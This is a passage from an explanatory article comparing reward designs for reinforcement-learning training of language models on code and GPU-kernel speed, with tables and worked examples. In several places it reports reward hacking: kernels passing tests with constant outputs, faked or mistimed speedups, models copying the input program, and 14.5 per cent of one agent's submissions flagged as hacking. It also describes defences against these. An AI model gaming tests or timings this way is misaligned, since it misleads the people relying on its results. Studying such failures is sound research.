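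For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a reward equal to the raw speedup over the compiler for correct kernels and −1 for wrong ones. The table gives the results on KernelBench, where each speedup is a geometric mean over correct kernels.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Faster than the compiler | Speedup over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
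| Levels | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The level reward has an advantage in the fourth column because beating the compiler is almost exactly what it rewards. Its result in the last column is more surprising, since the levels give no credit for going far beyond the compiler. A kernel that fuses several operations may beat the compiler by a wide margin once it works, and the evaluation keeps the fastest kernel from up to 200 turns. The paper lists only one result per reward, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but 36 percentage points seems too large to be due to chance.

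Dai and colleagues also took several measures against reward hacking. File permissions stop the model from changing the test and timing scripts, and the system blocks calls to PyTorch's neural-network functions while the kernel runs. The model cannot search the web. The researchers discarded training tasks whose output barely changes with the input, because a kernel could pass them by returning a constant. The system still tests each kernel on only five random inputs, as in the original KernelBench, so rare errors can go undetected. The published ablations don't test these measures separately.

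### RLPF: the share of the gap closed

*RLPF* uses a baseline program and a faster one by a human expert for every task. The reward depends mainly on how much of the difference between them the model's program closes:

gap closed = (baseline time − program time) / (baseline time − expert time), limited to the range 0 to 1.

A correct program earns another 0.16 if it beats the baseline and a further 0.10 if it at least matches the expert. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 seconds and the model's program 4 seconds. The model's program closes (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75 of the gap and earns 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. Matching the expert would earn 1 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 1.26.

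Every correct program earns at least 0.15. Incorrect answers earn less, depending on how far they get: −0.05 for an answer with no usable program, 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.05 for a crash, and 0.10 for wrong output. These different rewards give GRPO something to compare when every program in a group fails.

The 0.16 bonus lets small speedups earn more than the 0.15 minimum. A program that closes a twentieth of the gap earns 0.21. Without the bonus, it would earn only the minimum, the same as a correct program slower than the baseline.

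Four of the trained model's programs show how far speedup and gap closed can diverge:

| Task | Speedup over the baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sum | 101.1 | 0.99 |
| Decoding packed integers | 1.43 | 0.54 |
| Extracting fields from JSON data | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Looking up intervals | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The JSON program gained less speed than the integer decoder but reached the expert's level. The two figures imply that the expert's decoder was about 2.3 times as fast as the baseline, so the decoder had more speed left to gain.

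The measure is less informative when the expert's program is much faster than the baseline, because it counts seconds saved. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 0.1, a program that takes 1 second closes 91 per cent of the gap but is still ten times as slow as the expert's. For the parallel sum, the rounded figures imply that the expert's program was at least twice as fast as the model's, even though the model's scored 0.99.

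When the gap is very small, on the other hand, a small timing error can change the reward a lot. If the baseline takes 1 second and the expert's program takes 0.95 seconds, an error of 0.02 seconds changes the fraction of the gap closed by 0.4. The system times each program only once during training, although the evaluation uses the median of three runs.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. In the table, failed programs count as closing none of the gap.

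| Training reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Full reward without the 0.10 bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 19.6% | 25.1% |

Most of the gain over the untrained model comes from correctness. Correct programs closed about 73 per cent of the gap before training and 71 per cent after (the last column divided by the first), though the trained model solved many more tasks. After correctness-only training, the figure was 58 per cent, so the speed part of the reward seems to have helped.

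The last row of the table makes the comparison harder to trust. Removing a bonus that only the fastest programs can earn lowered correctness by almost 15 points, to well below the score with no speed reward. Variation between training runs may explain much of that drop, and the researchers say their results cannot establish that each component is necessary. On tasks from EffiBench-X, a different benchmark, the trained model's programs were on average 3.9 per cent faster than the untrained model's where both were correct.

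Some improvements over the baseline are also very small. Of the 142 programs that beat it, 27 had a speedup below 1.05, too small to pass CUDA Agent's margin. On one family of interval-lookup tasks, the model beat the baseline 18 times out of 19 but closed only 1 per cent of the gap on average.

### A logarithm with a cap

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, trained Qwen3-32B to translate C and PyTorch programs into CUDA. They score the speed of a correct kernel as

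speed score = log₂(speedup), limited to the range −0.5 to 4.

Each doubling of speed adds 1 to the score, so going from 1 to 2 times the original speed adds as much as going from 8 to 16. The score is capped at 4, which corresponds to a 16-fold speedup, so a faked or mistimed thousandfold speedup earns 4 rather than 1,000.

The formula uses the median of five running times, although the description of the test system mentions their average. If four runs take 1 second and one takes 3, the median is 1 second and the average 1.4. The researchers also subtract half the relative spread of the running times to discourage unstable kernels, but this can penalise a good kernel for disturbances on the machine.

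The cap also means that a kernel 16 times as fast as the original earns the same reward as one 100 times as fast. On the researchers' own C programs, the trained model's average speedup was 11.0, so many of its kernels may already have been near or above the cap.

This design protects correctness less well than the other two. A kernel that fails some tests receives a penalty equal to twice the fraction it fails, so failing one test in five brings a penalty of 0.4. A correct kernel that takes 1.5 times as long as the original does worse, with a speed score of −0.5.

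The reward also includes a structural score for every kernel, correct or not. A small neural network, already trained to score the faster of two kernels higher, calculates it from features of the code, such as how the kernel reads memory and how many threads it uses. As in an additive blend, an incorrect kernel can earn credit for having features of fast code.

On 290 C programs, counting the best of five attempts, correctness rose from 72 to 89 per cent and the average speedup from 6.2 to 11.0. Without the structural score, correctness was 81 per cent and the average speedup was 9.3, so the score helped in this comparison despite the missing gate. None of the experiments tests the logarithm or the cap separately.

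The comparison on KernelBench is doubtful. Mahmud and colleagues report 93 per cent correct kernels and a speedup of 6.41, but three of the baseline results in their table are identical to those Baronio and colleagues published for Kevin, o4-mini and QwQ-32B on a different set of 100 tasks. The table lists the QwQ figures under Qwen3-32B. It also gives CUDA Agent 86 per cent correctness, compared with 98.8 per cent in that project's own evaluation.

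### Three programs on four scales

In an example task, the baseline takes 10 seconds, the compiler's version takes 5 and the expert's program takes 2. The model writes three correct programs that take 8, 4 and 0.5 seconds. The last column gives the advantage of the 4-second program, without division by the standard deviation. The clipped logarithm leaves out both the penalty for unstable times and the structural score.

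| Scale | 8 s | 4 s | 0.5 s | Advantage of the 4 s program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 1.25 | 2.5 | 20 | −5.42 |
| Levels | 2 | 3 | 3 | +0.33 |
| Gap closed, with bonuses | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.26 | +0.05 |
| Clipped logarithm | 0.32 | 1.32 | 4 | −0.56 |

No scale rewards a slower program more than a faster one, although the levels give the two fastest programs the same reward. The gaps between rewards differ enough across the scales to change what the model learns. Raw speedup and the logarithm push the model away from the 4-second program because the 0.5-second program earns so much more, while the levels reinforce both equally.

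The choice of reward scale can even change which of two tasks scores higher. On the logarithmic scale, the integer decoder from the RLPF project scores 0.52 and the JSON program 0.34. With gap closed and bonuses, the decoder scores 0.70 and the JSON program 1.26.

For groups that contain only correct programs, the choice between gap closed and plain seconds makes little difference if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Within the limits of 0 and 1, the gap formula only shifts and rescales the running times, and GRPO then removes both effects. The choice matters more when the reward includes bonuses or reaches a limit, and in groups with wrong programs, where the scale determines how much speed counts relative to correctness.

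### Operations per second on a supercomputer

In *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) at first avoided unequal tasks by training on only one task, multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices. Their model, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B, writes C code that runs on a supercomputer at Nagoya University. A correct program's reward is its speed in GFLOPS (billions of arithmetic operations per second). Rewards for failures range from −10 for a wrong result to −100 for an unusable answer or a forbidden library call.

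The system averages three runs after one warm-up. The runs are extremely short, about 60 microseconds for a program at 549 GFLOPS. But speeds ranged from 7 to 549 GFLOPS, so large improvements should still be distinguishable from timing noise.

Training with raw GFLOPS was erratic. One run jumped from 54 to 225 GFLOPS near the end, while another reached 128 and then fell back to about 50.

In a second experiment, the researchers introduced stages that allow different optimisation techniques. Programs in the early stages cannot reach the speeds possible later, so the tasks again had unequal room for speedup. They changed the reward to the program's speed as a percentage of the fastest in its group. For example, if two correct programs reach 5 and 10 GFLOPS and a third program earns −100, the difference between the raw rewards of 5 and 10 is small compared with their distance from −100. As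 percentages, the two rewards become 50 and 100.

With this reward and the staged search, the best program reached 549 GFLOPS, about a fifth of the machine's theoretical peak. The same search without updates to the model reached 474 GFLOPS, so most of the speed came from the model's existing abilities and the search. Many of the programs left out boundary checks and would fail on other matrix sizes. Mikasa and colleagues acknowledge that the model had overfitted to the one size.

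### Beating the reference

The designs need different information before training can start, and they respond differently once the model does better than expected.

| Reward | What it needs | Once the model beats the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | A baseline | Keeps rising |
| Levels | Two baselines and a margin | Stays at 3 once both are beaten |
| Gap closed | A baseline and a clearly faster expert program | Stays at 1.26 |
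| Clipped logarithm | A baseline and limits | Keeps rising up to a 16-fold speedup |
| Share of the group's best | At least one correct program in the group | Has no outside reference |

A reward with a maximum is no longer useful once every program in a group earns that maximum. CUDA Agent is close to that point on KernelBench, where it beats the compiler on 96.8 per cent of tasks. Scoring each program's speed as a percentage of the group's best avoids this problem, but the best program gets 100 even if the whole group is slow, and one faked speed would lower the scores of all the legitimate programs.

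A stronger reference postpones the problem, but expert programs are expensive. *RLPF* also tested correct programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as references. The model trained with them closed 36.5 per cent of the gap on the test tasks, compared with 38.6 per cent when trained with human references. A model can supply a reference only for tasks it solves, and its program may miss improvements that an expert would find.

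An expert's program may also be far from the best possible. *KernelShift* (2026) compares running times with a theoretical minimum, based on how fast the processor can calculate and move data. Expert programs from two software libraries reached only 7 to 8 per cent of the maximum speed this implies, and the best agents' programs reached two to three times as much. In a third library, the expert programs reached 43 per cent and were faster than every agent's.

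Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use such a limit to score GPU kernels. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the estimated hardware limit, so a kernel that beats the baseline can still improve its score. NVIDIA's own optimisation agent had a median score of 0.732. They built the scale for a benchmark, but it could also be used as a training reward. It would need protection against cheating, since the evaluation flagged 14.5 per cent of the agent's submissions as reward hacking.

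Another approach gives rare fast programs more weight instead of less. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward scale into thin slices and splits the credit for each slice equally among the programs that reach it. If three programs earn 0.1 and a fourth earns 0.8, all four share the credit up to 0.1, and the fourth gets all the credit above that. The fourth program's weight is 0.1 / 4 + 0.7 = 0.725, which is 29 times that of each of the others, although its reward is only eight times as high.

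In the code-optimisation experiment, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the program they were supposed to improve. With the new weights, the best of 1,024 attempts reached a 7.7-fold speedup. The method gives the same extra weight to a program that looks fast because of a timing error or a hack, so it depends more on accurate measurement than levels or a capped logarithm do.
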